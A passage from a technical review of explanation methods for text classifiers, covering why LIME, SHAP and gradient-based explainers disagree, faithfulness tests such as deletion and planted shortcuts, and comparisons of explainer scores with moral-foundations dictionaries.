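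This is a useful warning against treating any low correlation as a sign that an explainer has failed. Taken strictly, though, the condition leaves very little to compare. LIME with Kernel SHAP's weights and the same masked copies is Kernel SHAP, apart from LIME's limit on the number of words. Two explainers that share every choice can disagree only because of approximation errors or software bugs.

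Comparing explainers that compute different quantities can also reveal interactions between words. If a model's output is a sum of separate word effects, leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are identical as long as both methods remove words in the same way. A leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.5 for "great" therefore prove that it interacts with another word. Someone who saw only the leave-one-out score might think "great" had no influence, and someone who saw only the Shapley value might expect the output to fall without it.

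Sarpong and Commey also suggest an order for checking a disagreement. A researcher should first check that both explainers score the same output and the same units of text, then compare their value functions and baselines, and then measure the approximation error by repeating the calculation with more samples or steps. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement between the methods.

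### Differences that researchers can avoid

Much disagreement comes from settings that a researcher could make the same for both explainers, or at least report.

One reason explainers give different answers is the choice of baseline. If one coordinate of a word's embedding is 0.5 and the model multiplies it by 0.3, integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives it a score of 0.3 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.15. If the baseline is instead the padding token's embedding, which has 0.8 in that coordinate, the score is 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.09. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which integrated gradients gave most features a different sign with a zero baseline than with an average baseline. They don't consider this a fault of the method, since choosing a different baseline means asking a different question, but they object to papers that don't report the baseline.

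Explainers that remove words make a similar choice between deleting a word and replacing it with a mask or unknown-word token. In the formula for the one-layer model, a word's LIME score depends on the replacement token. "Questionable" had a score of −0.09 when the unknown-word token contributed nothing. If that token had the same contribution as "questionable" (−2) and the same attention weight, the score would be 0. Lopardo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the replacement token's embedding carefully.

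SHAP also requires a choice of value function. The function can replace removed words with reference values regardless of the remaining words, or average over texts that would plausibly contain the remaining words. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two approaches agree in general only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not.

The unit of text being scored can also change a ranking. Suppose a tokenizer splits "unfulfilling" into three pieces with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and keeps "drama" as a single token with a score of 0.4. Adding up the pieces gives "unfulfilling" a score of 0.6, which ranks it above "drama", but averaging them gives it 0.2, which ranks it below. Methods also differ on repeated words. LIME removes every occurrence of a word at once and gives them all one score, while gradient methods score each occurrence separately.

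Scores also depend on which model output is being explained. Suppose two words each add 3 to a logit of 0. Leave-one-out gives each word a score of 3 when it explains the logit, but only about 0.045 when it explains the probability, because removing either word lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.953.

Finally, two programs with the same name may not do the same calculation. The original LIME paper selects words with the lasso, but Mardaoui and Garreau say the default program fits a ridge regression, which shrinks the scores only slightly. The program also multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so a bandwidth of 25 in the code is 0.25 in the formula. A researcher who entered 0.25 in the code would get an extremely narrow weighting.

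### How much random sampling lowers the correlation

LIME and Kernel SHAP estimate their scores from randomly altered copies of the text, so the scores contain noise. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's scores settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, but the number their theorem requires is impractical. It includes the factor e^(10/ν²), where ν is the bandwidth, and at the default bandwidth of 0.25 that factor alone is about 10⁶⁹. Fewer copies may be enough, because the theorem gives a sufficient number, not the smallest one. LIME uses 5,000 copies by default, and a researcher has to measure whether that is enough for a particular text.

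The simplest measurement is the correlation between two runs of the explainer, known as its reliability. A formula shows how far it limits the correlation with another explainer:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The true correlation is the one the two explainers' scores would have without noise. The formula follows from the definition of Pearson correlation. Independent noise doesn't change the covariance between the two sets of scores on average, but it increases the variance of each set, and the variances are in the denominator.

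If LIME has a reliability of 0.5 on some text and Kernel SHAP has 0.8, their expected correlation is at most √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63, even if the two would agree perfectly without noise. An observed correlation of 0.3 would then correspond to a noise-free correlation of about 0.3/0.63 = 0.47.

The formula assumes the two explainers' errors are independent. If both use the same masked copies, their errors may be similar, and the observed correlation can exceed the limit. The formula applies to Pearson correlation, and only roughly to Kendall's tau or top-k agreement.

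An explainer without random steps gives the same result on every run, so its reliability is 1. The observed correlation between two such explainers, like integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, therefore needs no correction.

### Training a model so that explainers agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead of the explainers. They add a penalty for disagreement during training:

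total loss = (1 − λ) × classification loss + λ × disagreement between two explainers

The disagreement term falls as the Pearson and Spearman correlations between the two explainers rise, and λ sets the term's weight. The explainers are the gradient and integrated gradients, because training requires differentiable scores.

They tested this on small neural networks trained on three tabular datasets, not on language models. For California house prices, the gradient and integrated gradients put 87% of feature pairs in the same order after ordinary training and 96% after training with the penalty. The penalty also raised agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, from 56% to 79%. If there are no ties, this is a rise in tau from 0.12 to 0.58. On a dataset about electricity prices, the penalty reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

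This is probably because the penalty makes the model more linear. In a linear model, the slope at any input equals the average slope along the path from the baseline to that input. This fits the theory of Han and colleagues, in which explainers disagree much less when the model is linear.

But explainers that agree aren't necessarily accurate. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that consensus doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable, though they think it may justify more trust and makes the choice of explainer less important. That trust is harder to justify when the model was trained to make explainers agree. Agreement on an ordinary model is at least weak evidence of accuracy, but after this training it is a result of the loss function. Bilodeau and colleagues constructed models for which explainers agree completely and the user still can't tell what the model does near the input.

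The best defence of the method is that a nearly linear model is easier to describe with one score per word. For the review with "great", "superb" and "fun", a linear model could give "great" and "superb" 0.5 each, and leave-one-out and Shapley values would both match those scores. But the model would then output 0.5 instead of 1 for a review that contains only "great". The explainers would agree because the model had changed, and if the original rule was right, the new model would be wrong about every review that uses just one of the two words.

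## Tests against the model's own behaviour

When explainers give conflicting scores for a prediction, researchers can check each set of scores against the model's behaviour. They can remove the words an explainer ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes, or train a model to rely on particular words and check which explainers identify those words. Some test whether an explainer gives similar scores when the model processes texts in similar ways, or whether its top words are enough to predict the model's answers. These tests measure faithfulness rather than plausibility, because nobody has to decide which words ought to matter.

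### Removing the highest-scoring words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define two deletion measures. With f for the probability of the predicted class, x for the text and r for the explainer's top words, they are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" a 0.91 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.55 without "best" and "unpredictable", and to 0.86 with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.36, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the two words. Despite the name, lower sufficiency is better, because it means the two words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

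The two measures can favour different explainers, and so can the number of words in r. Take the classifier that outputs 1 for "great" or "superb" and adds 0.3 for "fun". For a review with all three words, leave-one-out ranks "fun" first and Shapley values rank it last:

| Words in r | Measure | Leave-one-out | Shapley values | Better explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 0 | Leave-one-out |
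| 1 | Sufficiency | 1.0 | 0.3 | Shapley values |
| 2 | Comprehensiveness | 0.3 | 1.0 | Shapley values |
| 2 | Sufficiency | 0 | 0.3 | Leave-one-out |

DeYoung and colleagues reduce the dependence on one cut-off by testing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaging the results. They compared LIME, the gradient, attention and random scores on five datasets, using a classifier that combines BERT with an LSTM. The table gives comprehensiveness:

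| Dataset | LIME | Gradient | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| e-SNLI (natural language inference) | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

LIME also had the best sufficiency on all five datasets. On e-SNLI, the words with the highest attention had a sufficiency of 0.58, worse than the 0.49 for random words (lower is better). The texts in the other two datasets are too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used an LSTM without it. No explainer's comprehensiveness reached 0.05 on either of these datasets.

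LIME may have an advantage in such tests because it estimates its scores by removing words. Leave-one-out has a clearer advantage when r is a single word, because it picks the word whose removal lowers the output most, so no explainer can have a higher comprehensiveness. Such an advantage is reasonable if the user wants to know what would happen without certain words, but it makes deletion tests a poor basis for ranking explainers in general.

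### Texts unlike the training data

Deletion tests give the model texts such as "the year's and most comedy", which are unlike anything in its training data. The output may change because an important word is missing or because the remaining text is odd. The problem is worse for sufficiency tests, where the model may receive only two or three words. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which models still made confident predictions after most of their input was removed, even when the remaining words looked like nonsense to people.

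Random deletion also produces odd texts, but in the table above it lowered the probability by only 0.03 to 0.08, so oddness alone is unlikely to explain LIME's results. This check is only partial, because random deletion often removes words like "the", which may leave a less odd text than removing nouns and adjectives.

A developer could also exploit the difference between complete and altered texts. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects whether the model has received a complete or an altered text. The procedure greatly improved the combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing the F1. On two datasets, random word scores had higher comprehensiveness with the procedure than LIME had without it. Good deletion scores are therefore weak evidence if the developer designed the model with the test in mind.

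Hooker and colleagues (2019), working with images, proposed removing the top-ranked parts from the training data as well and retraining the model, so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar. However, the test then measures how well a new model can do without the removed words, rather than how much the original model used them. Even if an explainer correctly finds that the original model relies on "great", the new model may learn to use "superb" and do just as well. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports that Madsen, Meade and colleagues applied this approach to LSTMs and found that the results depend on the task.

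### Planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues trained models on data in which they knew which words decided the label. They studied shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data but fail elsewhere. Shortcuts also occur in practice. Earlier studies had found that when a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", the rest of the review has little effect on BERT's prediction.

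They added made-up tokens to texts from SST-2, IMDb and a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The tokens follow one of three rules:

- Single token: one token always means label 0 and another always means label 1.
- Token in context: these tokens decide the label only if a third made-up token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and the one that comes first decides the label.

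Bastings and colleagues added the altered texts to the original data, making each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model had to learn the combination.

They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, BERT was right at least 99.7% of the time and the LSTM at least 99.8%. Models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing, so nothing else in these texts predicted the label.

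The main measure is precision, the share of an explainer's top k tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. For a one-token shortcut, precision is how often the explainer ranks that token first. The table averages the published values over the three datasets, and the two-token columns also average over both two-token rules.

| Explainer | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
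|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Euclidean norm | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The gradient norm is the best explanation method for BERT but one of the worst for the LSTM. Gradient × input always ranks the single token first for the LSTM but does so less than half the time for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this.

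Small changes in configuration matter as much as the choice of explainer. The positive and negative numbers in a token's gradient cancel out in a mean, so a token with the gradient (0.5, −0.5, 0.1, −0.1) has a mean of 0 but a Euclidean norm of 0.72. For BERT, using the mean instead of the norm lowers single-token precision from 0.99 to 0.41. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021) found planted tokens in only 12% to 13% of cases.

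Integrated gradients' results depend on both the baseline and the output being explained. With the mask token as the baseline, explaining BERT's probability instead of its logit lowers single-token precision from 0.80 to 0.52. Using more steps makes little difference. LIME needs enough masked copies of the text. On the toxic comments, its single-token precision for BERT rises from 0.67 with 100 copies to 0.98 with 1,000. LIME also usually works better when it replaces words with the unknown-word token instead of deleting them.

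Bastings and colleagues also report how far down the ranking a user must go to find every shortcut token. For the LSTM and the token-in-context rule on IMDb, gradient × input needs 212 words on average, while a random ranking needs 161. An explainer that had only missed a token would do about as well as random. Gradient × input probably does worse because one of the two tokens often gets a strongly negative score, which puts it near the bottom of a ranking by signed scores. Ranking by magnitude might have put it near the top. The gradient norm has no negative scores, so it can't rank a token low for this reason, which may explain part of its lead on BERT.

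All results come from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The planted rules are also far simpler and stronger than most of what a classifier learns. An explainer that misses a token that decides the label on its own is unlikely to be reliable for subtler cues, but one that finds it may still give misleading scores for an ordinary review. LIME's results for BERT show that an explainer can do well on single tokens but not on pairs.

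### Five properties on three kinds of model

Atanasova and colleagues tested a larger range of explainers on e-SNLI, long film reviews and tweets labelled by sentiment. They trained five copies each of BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (an older type of model that looks for short patterns of neighbouring words). The explainers were the gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation (a gradient method that passes back only non-negative values), LIME, a sampled version of Shapley values, and occlusion, which is leave-one-out with the word's embedding set to zero.

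They measured five properties. One is agreement with the words that people marked, which concerns plausibility. The other four concern the model:

- Faithfulness: how fast the model's F1 falls as words are masked in order of their scores, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.
- Confidence indication: how well the difference between a text's scores for the predicted class and for the other classes predicts the model's confidence.
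- Rationale consistency: whether two copies of a model with similar internal activations for a text also get similar word scores.
- Dataset consistency: the same comparison for two texts and one model.

The table shows faithfulness for BERT as the area under the F1 curve. A lower value is better because it means F1 fell sooner.

| Explainer | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
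| Gradient × input, norm | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
| Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

On e-SNLI and the tweets, the gradient methods with a norm do best. On the film reviews, which average 835 tokens, no explainer clearly beats random scores. The gradient's lead of 0.2 is negligible compared with the standard deviation of about 9 across the five copies of BERT.

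The two rows for gradient × input again show the effect of configuration. The version with a mean divides the usual dot product by the number of embedding dimensions, so it ranks words exactly as standard gradient × input does. The version with a norm, which did well in this study, is a different explainer with the same name. Someone who read that "gradient × input" did well and used the standard formula would get the version that did badly.

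Shapley values, LIME and occlusion did best on confidence indication. Atanasova and colleagues expected this because these methods calculate their scores from changes in the model's confidence. No explainer was best at rationale consistency in every case. The two consistency measures give only indirect evidence of faithfulness, since they rely on the assumption that similar average activations mean similar reasons for a prediction.

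When scores were averaged over all five properties, a gradient method came first or second for each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and LIME came first for two. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are best overall. But the average gives agreement with people the same weight as faithfulness, and it can rank random scores above explanation methods. For BERT on film reviews, random scores averaged 0.52, Shapley values 0.48 and occlusion 0.32.

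### Examples from misogyny detection

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned BERT models to detect misogynous tweets in English and Italian, with F1 scores of 69% and 80% respectively. They compared four explanation methods, namely gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion (SOC), which removes a word and averages the effect over different versions of the surrounding words. They tested faithfulness by erasing one token at a time and checking whether the model's predicted probability changed as the explanation scores suggested.

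For example, the English model wrongly classified "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. Erasing "woman" lowered the probability of that label by 0.48, while erasing any other word changed it by about 0.01 or less. SHAP gave "woman" a score of 0.78 and SOC gave it 0.52, with all other scores close to zero or negative. The gradient method gave "woman" 0.27 and "smart" almost as much, 0.25, while integrated gradients gave "woman" −0.20. Attanasio and colleagues recommend SHAP and SOC, and consider the gradient methods inconsistent. They also advise against attention, because its pattern changed completely between layers and heads.

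The evidence consists of individual examples, not averages over a dataset, and the numbers are less clear-cut than the conclusion. The word a method scores highest by magnitude is not always the one whose removal changes the probability most. Across seven of the printed texts, the two match six times for the gradient, six for SOC, five for SHAP and two for integrated gradients. The gradient usually finds the word with the largest effect, but its scores are close together and don't show whether a word raises or lowers the probability.

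SHAP and SOC also make mistakes. An Italian example begins with a vulgar two-word interjection that isn't misogynous, although the rest of the sentence is. Erasing only the first word raises the probability of misogyny by 0.95, and erasing only the second raises it by 0.80. SHAP gives the first word −0.69 but the second only −0.01. Attanasio and colleagues count this explanation as faithful, yet a reader would think from it that the second word had no effect. The test assumes that each word acts independently, but these two don't.

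### Decision trees that imitate BERT

Researchers can also test how well an explainer's top words summarise the whole model. Agiollo and colleagues did this in 2024 with the pooled scores of their seven explainers. For each explainer, they took the K lemmas with the highest average scores for each class. They recorded which of these lemmas occurred in each text and which pairs occurred within five tokens of each other, then trained a decision tree to predict BERT's answer from this information alone. One tree for YouTube comments uses the lemma "subscribe" and the misspelling "suscribe" as signs of spam.

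Fidelity is the percentage of texts for which the tree and BERT give the same answer. With 150 lemmas per class, it was:

| Explainer | SMS spam | YouTube spam | Baltimore tweets | Election tweets | Hurricane Sandy tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 89.8 | 72.4 | 93.2 | 74.7 | 59.8 |
| Gradient × input | 90.2 | 72.4 | 93.2 | 74.7 | 60.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 86.8 | 86.4 | 93.5 | 74.1 | 58.8 |
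| LRP | 86.6 | 68.8 | 93.0 | 75.4 | 60.0 |
| Attention tracing | 89.0 | 70.8 | 92.3 | 66.8 | 49.8 |
| SHAP | 86.6 | 80.8 | 94.1 | 69.5 | 57.2 |
| LIME | 86.2 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 74.5 | 60.3 |

LIME leads by a wide margin on the YouTube comments but comes last on the text messages, where gradient × input leads. Agiollo and colleagues suggest that LIME is among the more reliable explainers because its trees have higher fidelity in most scenarios, but its lead over gradient × input on the hurricane tweets is less than 0.1 points.

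The SMS results look much less impressive when compared with a tree that labels every message "not spam". Such a tree would agree with BERT about 87% of the time, because about 87% of the messages in this public collection are usually counted as legitimate and BERT classifies almost all of them correctly. Four of the seven explainers do no better. LIME's fidelity stays at 86.2% with 50, 100 and 150 lemmas, as one would expect if its tree labelled nearly every message legitimate. All the SMS figures are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test on 500 messages. If so, the gradient × input tree agrees with BERT on about 16 more messages than the constant tree would, and on two more than the plain gradient tree. The Baltimore results, all between 92% and 95%, would need the same comparison before anyone could call them good.

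The trees also differ in size. For the election tweets, LRP's tree has 391 rules and a fidelity of 75.4%, while LIME's has 71 rules and a fidelity of 74.5%. Comparing fidelity alone therefore undervalues LIME's lemmas, which give almost the same fidelity with a much simpler tree.

High fidelity shows that an explainer's lemmas help predict BERT's answers, but not that BERT used them. If spam often contains both "subscribe" and "channel", a tree could imitate BERT well with "channel" even if BERT responded only to "subscribe". The tree also uses only the explainer's list of lemmas, not its scores, and learns its own rules from the data, so two explainers with the same top lemmas would get the same fidelity even if they ranked them differently or gave different scores for individual texts.

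### Does any explainer win consistently?

No explainer comes first in all of these tests, and two deletion tests on the same dataset can rank explainers differently. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues found that removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the probability more than twice as much as removing those the gradient ranked highest, while Atanasova and colleagues found the gradient clearly better than LIME for BERT. Differences in method could have contributed to this. DeYoung and colleagues put an LSTM on top of BERT, measured the probability and removed at most half of the words, while Atanasova and colleagues measured F1 and masked up to all of them. Deletion tests also don't always favour explainers that work by deletion, since occlusion was barely better than random in Atanasova and colleagues' study.

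Some narrower conclusions are better supported. For BERT, the gradient norm did well at finding planted shortcuts and in Atanasova and colleagues' deletion test on short texts. LIME is the strongest of the methods that don't need access to the model's internals, though it can fail on long texts. Standard gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline work well for LSTMs but are risky for BERT.

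A test on the model in question is more useful for choosing an explainer than these results. For example, a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on people's names could add a made-up name to the training data, always with the same label, then train a copy of the model and check which explainers rank that name first. Bastings and colleagues designed their method for this kind of use, and they recommend including rules with more than one token if the suspected shortcut could be a phrase.

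## Comparisons with human-made concept dictionaries

Deletion tests and planted shortcuts show whether an explainer finds words that matter to the model, but not whether people would connect those words with the label. For moral language, researchers can check this with a concept dictionary, which lists words that people have assigned to concepts such as care, harm or fairness. In 2023, Agiollo and colleagues compared the pooled scores of their seven explainers with two dictionaries of moral words and found no positive correlation for any explainer. The researchers attribute this to the explainers, but the classifier, the dictionaries or the measure of agreement could have produced the same result.

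### Two dictionaries of moral words

Both dictionaries follow moral foundations theory, according to which people everywhere have five basic kinds of moral intuition, called foundations. Each foundation has a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm, and these ten virtues and vices are the moral labels in the tweet corpus.

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) compiled the original Moral Foundations Dictionary for *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*. They chose the words themselves, using thesauruses and conversations with colleagues, and first used the list to compare sermons from Unitarian and Baptist churches. The dictionary has fewer than 500 entries, some of them word stems. Critics have pointed out that it contains rarely used words, such as "homologous" and "apostasy", and that it doesn't show how strongly a word expresses a concept.

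The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (2021) relies on ordinary readers instead. Its developers recruited 854 Americans and asked each of them to read 15 randomly chosen news articles, plus five that everyone read. For each article, a reader received one foundation at random and highlighted the passages that reflected it. The developers then discarded unsuitable data, such as highlights of fewer than three words, which left 36,011 highlights by 510 people. A word's score for a foundation is

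score = (times readers highlighted the word for the foundation)/(times readers looking for the foundation saw the word)

If readers looking for care and harm saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its score for that foundation would be 0.8.

| | Original dictionary | Extended dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Who selected the words | A few researchers | 510 readers |
| Size | Fewer than 500 entries | 3,270 words |
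| Categories | Virtue and vice of each foundation | Five foundations |
| Score | Listed or not listed | 0 to 1 for each foundation |

The extended dictionary also gives the average emotional tone of the highlights that contain a word, from −1 to 1.

People highlighted whole passages, so a high score means that a word often appears in morally relevant passages, whether or not it makes them morally relevant. For example, in the highlight "killed two people near the market", "market" counts as much as "killed".

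The two ways of building a dictionary lead to quite different results. The developers scored 1,985 other news articles with the extended dictionary and with a 2017 revision of the original one. The correlation between the two dictionaries' scores for the same category ranged from 0.16 for betrayal to 0.62 for harm, so no explainer could match both dictionaries perfectly.

### Seven explainers without a positive correlation

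Agiollo and colleagues treated each dictionary as another explainer. They calculated the Pearson correlation between an explainer's pooled scores and the dictionary's scores under different pooling rules. The results they show are for the tweets about the Baltimore protests against the death of Freddie Gray, for which their BERT classifier had a macro F1 of 64.5%.

They call the lack of any positive correlation alarming. BERT learns human-like concepts in most language tasks, so they think this classifier is very unlikely to have relied on concepts foreign to people. They conclude that the explainers don't fully reflect BERT's reasoning.

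BERT's success at other tasks shows that it can learn human-like concepts, but doesn't show that this classifier used them. Training rewards correct labels regardless of which words the model uses to reach them. In film reviews, for example, BERT relies on numerical ratings.

All seven explainers failed to match the dictionary, although most of them disagree with each other. A dictionary that didn't suit the tweets would explain all seven results at once, whereas if the explainers were the problem, each would have to miss the moral words in its own way. The explainers could still be the problem, because random scores wouldn't correlate with a dictionary either.

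The Baltimore tweets are a poor choice for this test because some labels are very rare. *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?* (Liscio, Araque and colleagues, 2023) reports label counts for the same corpus. Of the 5,593 Baltimore tweets, 621 are labelled betrayal, but only 40 are labelled purity, 28 degradation and 17 authority. With 70% of the tweets used for training, the classifier would have seen about 12 examples of authority, too few to learn a general concept. If the correlation is an average over labels, as in the comparisons between explainers, authority counts as much as betrayal.

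The extended dictionary creates another problem because it has one score for care and harm together, while the classifier treats them as separate labels. Agiollo and colleagues don't say how they matched the two. An invented example shows what could happen if they used the same dictionary score for both labels:

| Word | Dictionary, care and harm | Explainer, harm | Explainer, care |
|---|---|---|---|
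| kill | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| hurt | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| protect | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| street | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The explainer's scores make sense for all four words, but their correlation with the dictionary is 0.82 for harm and 0 for care, an average of 0.41. The dictionary's tone values could help separate words for care from words for harm.

### How high could the correlation be?

Even an explainer that finds every word in the dictionary can have a modest correlation with it. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 lemmas and the dictionary lists 20 of them under fairness. An explainer gives 100 lemmas a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. If h is the number of dictionary words among those 100, Pearson's formula becomes

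r = (1,000 × h − 100 × 20)/√(100 × 900 × 20 × 980) = (h − 2)/42

The table also shows how often a randomly chosen dictionary word outranks a randomly chosen other word, with ties counted as half:

| Dictionary words found | Pearson correlation | Dictionary word ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.43 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 58% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | −0.05 | 45% |

An explainer that finds all 20 words gets a correlation of only 0.43, because its 80 other high-scoring words count against it. The ranking measure depends much less on how short the dictionary is, so it would have been a better choice for this experiment.

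The short dictionary therefore limits how high the correlation can be, but it doesn't explain a correlation of zero. The correlation would be exactly zero only if the explainer found just two of the 20 words, the average for random selection.

Other limits, however, can bring the correlation much closer to zero. Suppose the explainer finds 10 of the 20 words, but its pooled scores have a reliability of only 0.3 because many lemmas occur once. The expected correlation falls from 0.19 to 0.19 × √0.3 = 0.10. If five of the ten moral labels have this correlation and the other five have none because the classifier learned them too poorly, the average is 0.05. The same calculation gives 0.12 for an explainer that finds all 20 words.

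This may explain why a study of LIME on the same corpus seems to contradict Agiollo and colleagues. In *Evaluating interpretability of state-of-the-art NLP models for predicting moral values*, Constantinescu, Liscio and Murukannaiah trained BERT, an LSTM and FastText (a simpler and faster classifier) on all seven collections. For each label, they chose a frequent word and used LIME to explain predictions for tweets containing it, some with that label and some with an unrelated one. They report that frequent, meaningful words from the Moral Foundations Dictionary generally have a very large effect on the predictions.

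Both findings could be correct. If LIME gave high scores to five frequent dictionary words and missed 15 rarer ones, readers of individual explanations would notice the five, but the correlation over 1,000 lemmas would be only 0.07. Constantinescu and colleagues also selected tweets for their frequent words typical of a label, so their results don't show how LIME scores the rest of the vocabulary.

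### Words that belong to an event

A classifier for tweets about one event can learn words that no general dictionary would list. Constantinescu and colleagues found that the most frequent words in tweets labelled betrayal include "traitor", "riots", "police" and "uprising". About 41% of these tweets come from the Baltimore collection, according to Liscio and colleagues' counts. A general dictionary might well list "traitor" under betrayal, but probably not "riots" or "police". "Uprising" is also among the most frequent words in tweets labelled loyalty, the opposite of betrayal.

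Agiollo and colleagues acknowledge that their Baltimore model may have learned concepts specific to the protests, but they don't test this. They also trained a model on all seven collections, because each event influences the moral content of its tweets. Comparing that model's explanations with the dictionaries would have shown whether the correlation rises when no single event dominates.

Liscio and colleagues provide some evidence for event-specific words. They built a separate BERT classifier for each collection, training it first on the other six collections and then on its own. They ran SHAP on every tweet and added up the scores of each lemma, which gave them a list of moral words for every label and collection. To make the lists comparable, they converted the totals to z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below the list's average. Some of their examples are:

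| Word | Label | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| equality | Fairness | All Lives Matter: 21.9 | Black Lives Matter: 27.7 |
| fraudulent | Cheating | All Lives Matter: 22.6 | Black Lives Matter: 16.0 |
| treason | Betrayal | All Lives Matter: 2.6 | Black Lives Matter: 24.6 |
| brotherhood | Purity | All Lives Matter: 26.9 | Black Lives Matter: 8.3 |
| embarrassing | Degradation | Hurricane Sandy: −0.1 | Baltimore protests: 27.2 |

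"Equality" and "fraudulent" score high in both collections and are the kind of words people would choose for fairness and cheating, so SHAP can find such words in this corpus. But "embarrassing" is strongly linked to degradation only in the Baltimore tweets.

Liscio and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate their method, so the examples don't show how common either kind of word is. The evidence also comes from SHAP, one of the explainers in question, so it can't prove which words BERT used. Liscio and colleagues consider the Baltimore lists low-quality because so few of the tweets have moral labels. The high score for "embarrassing" could come from a handful of tweets.

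The squared z-scores in a list add up to the number of words, so in a list of 3,000 lemmas, a word with a z-score of 27.2 accounts for 27.2²/3,000, or about 25%, of the total variance. If the pooled scores of Agiollo and colleagues contained similar extremes, the correlation for a label would depend heavily on whether the dictionary included those few words. Agiollo and colleagues' SHAP scores may be less extreme when averaged, since Liscio and colleagues' totals also reflect how often a word occurs.

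### Missing words and changing meanings

The dictionaries may also lack words that people would accept as moral. The extended dictionary draws on news articles from November 2016 to January 2017 and excludes the names of people, organisations and nations. Its developers advise caution with short texts such as tweets, which are less likely to contain any of the listed words. A dictionary also depends on the theory behind it. Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025), in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*, use readers' annotations to build one around the idea that morality is a form of cooperation.

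In the example with 1,000 lemmas, suppose people would accept 40 of the explainer's 80 other high-scoring words as fairness words. Adding those 40 to the dictionary would raise the correlation from 0.43 to 0.76, so missing words could make a good explainer look mediocre. But they could produce a correlation of zero only if the explainer also scored the listed words no higher than the rest.

Words can also have a moral meaning in one sentence and not in another. Haidt, in *Which party owns which words?*, searched the US congressional record for moral words and found many uses of "authority" with no moral meaning, such as "a leading authority of Islamic culture". He had seen the same problem in the study of sermons, where simple word counts supported most of the researchers' predictions. All the predictions held once the researchers read the words in context and counted only those that endorsed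 a moral foundation.

Even a word with a clear moral meaning can count towards different labels. Constantinescu and colleagues tested the sentence "we stand against all forms of injustice". BERT correctly predicted fairness, while the LSTM and FastText predicted cheating because of the word "injustice". A dictionary that lists "injustice" only under cheating would be wrong about its role in this sentence. A faithful explainer's positive and negative scores for the word might also cancel out when averaged.

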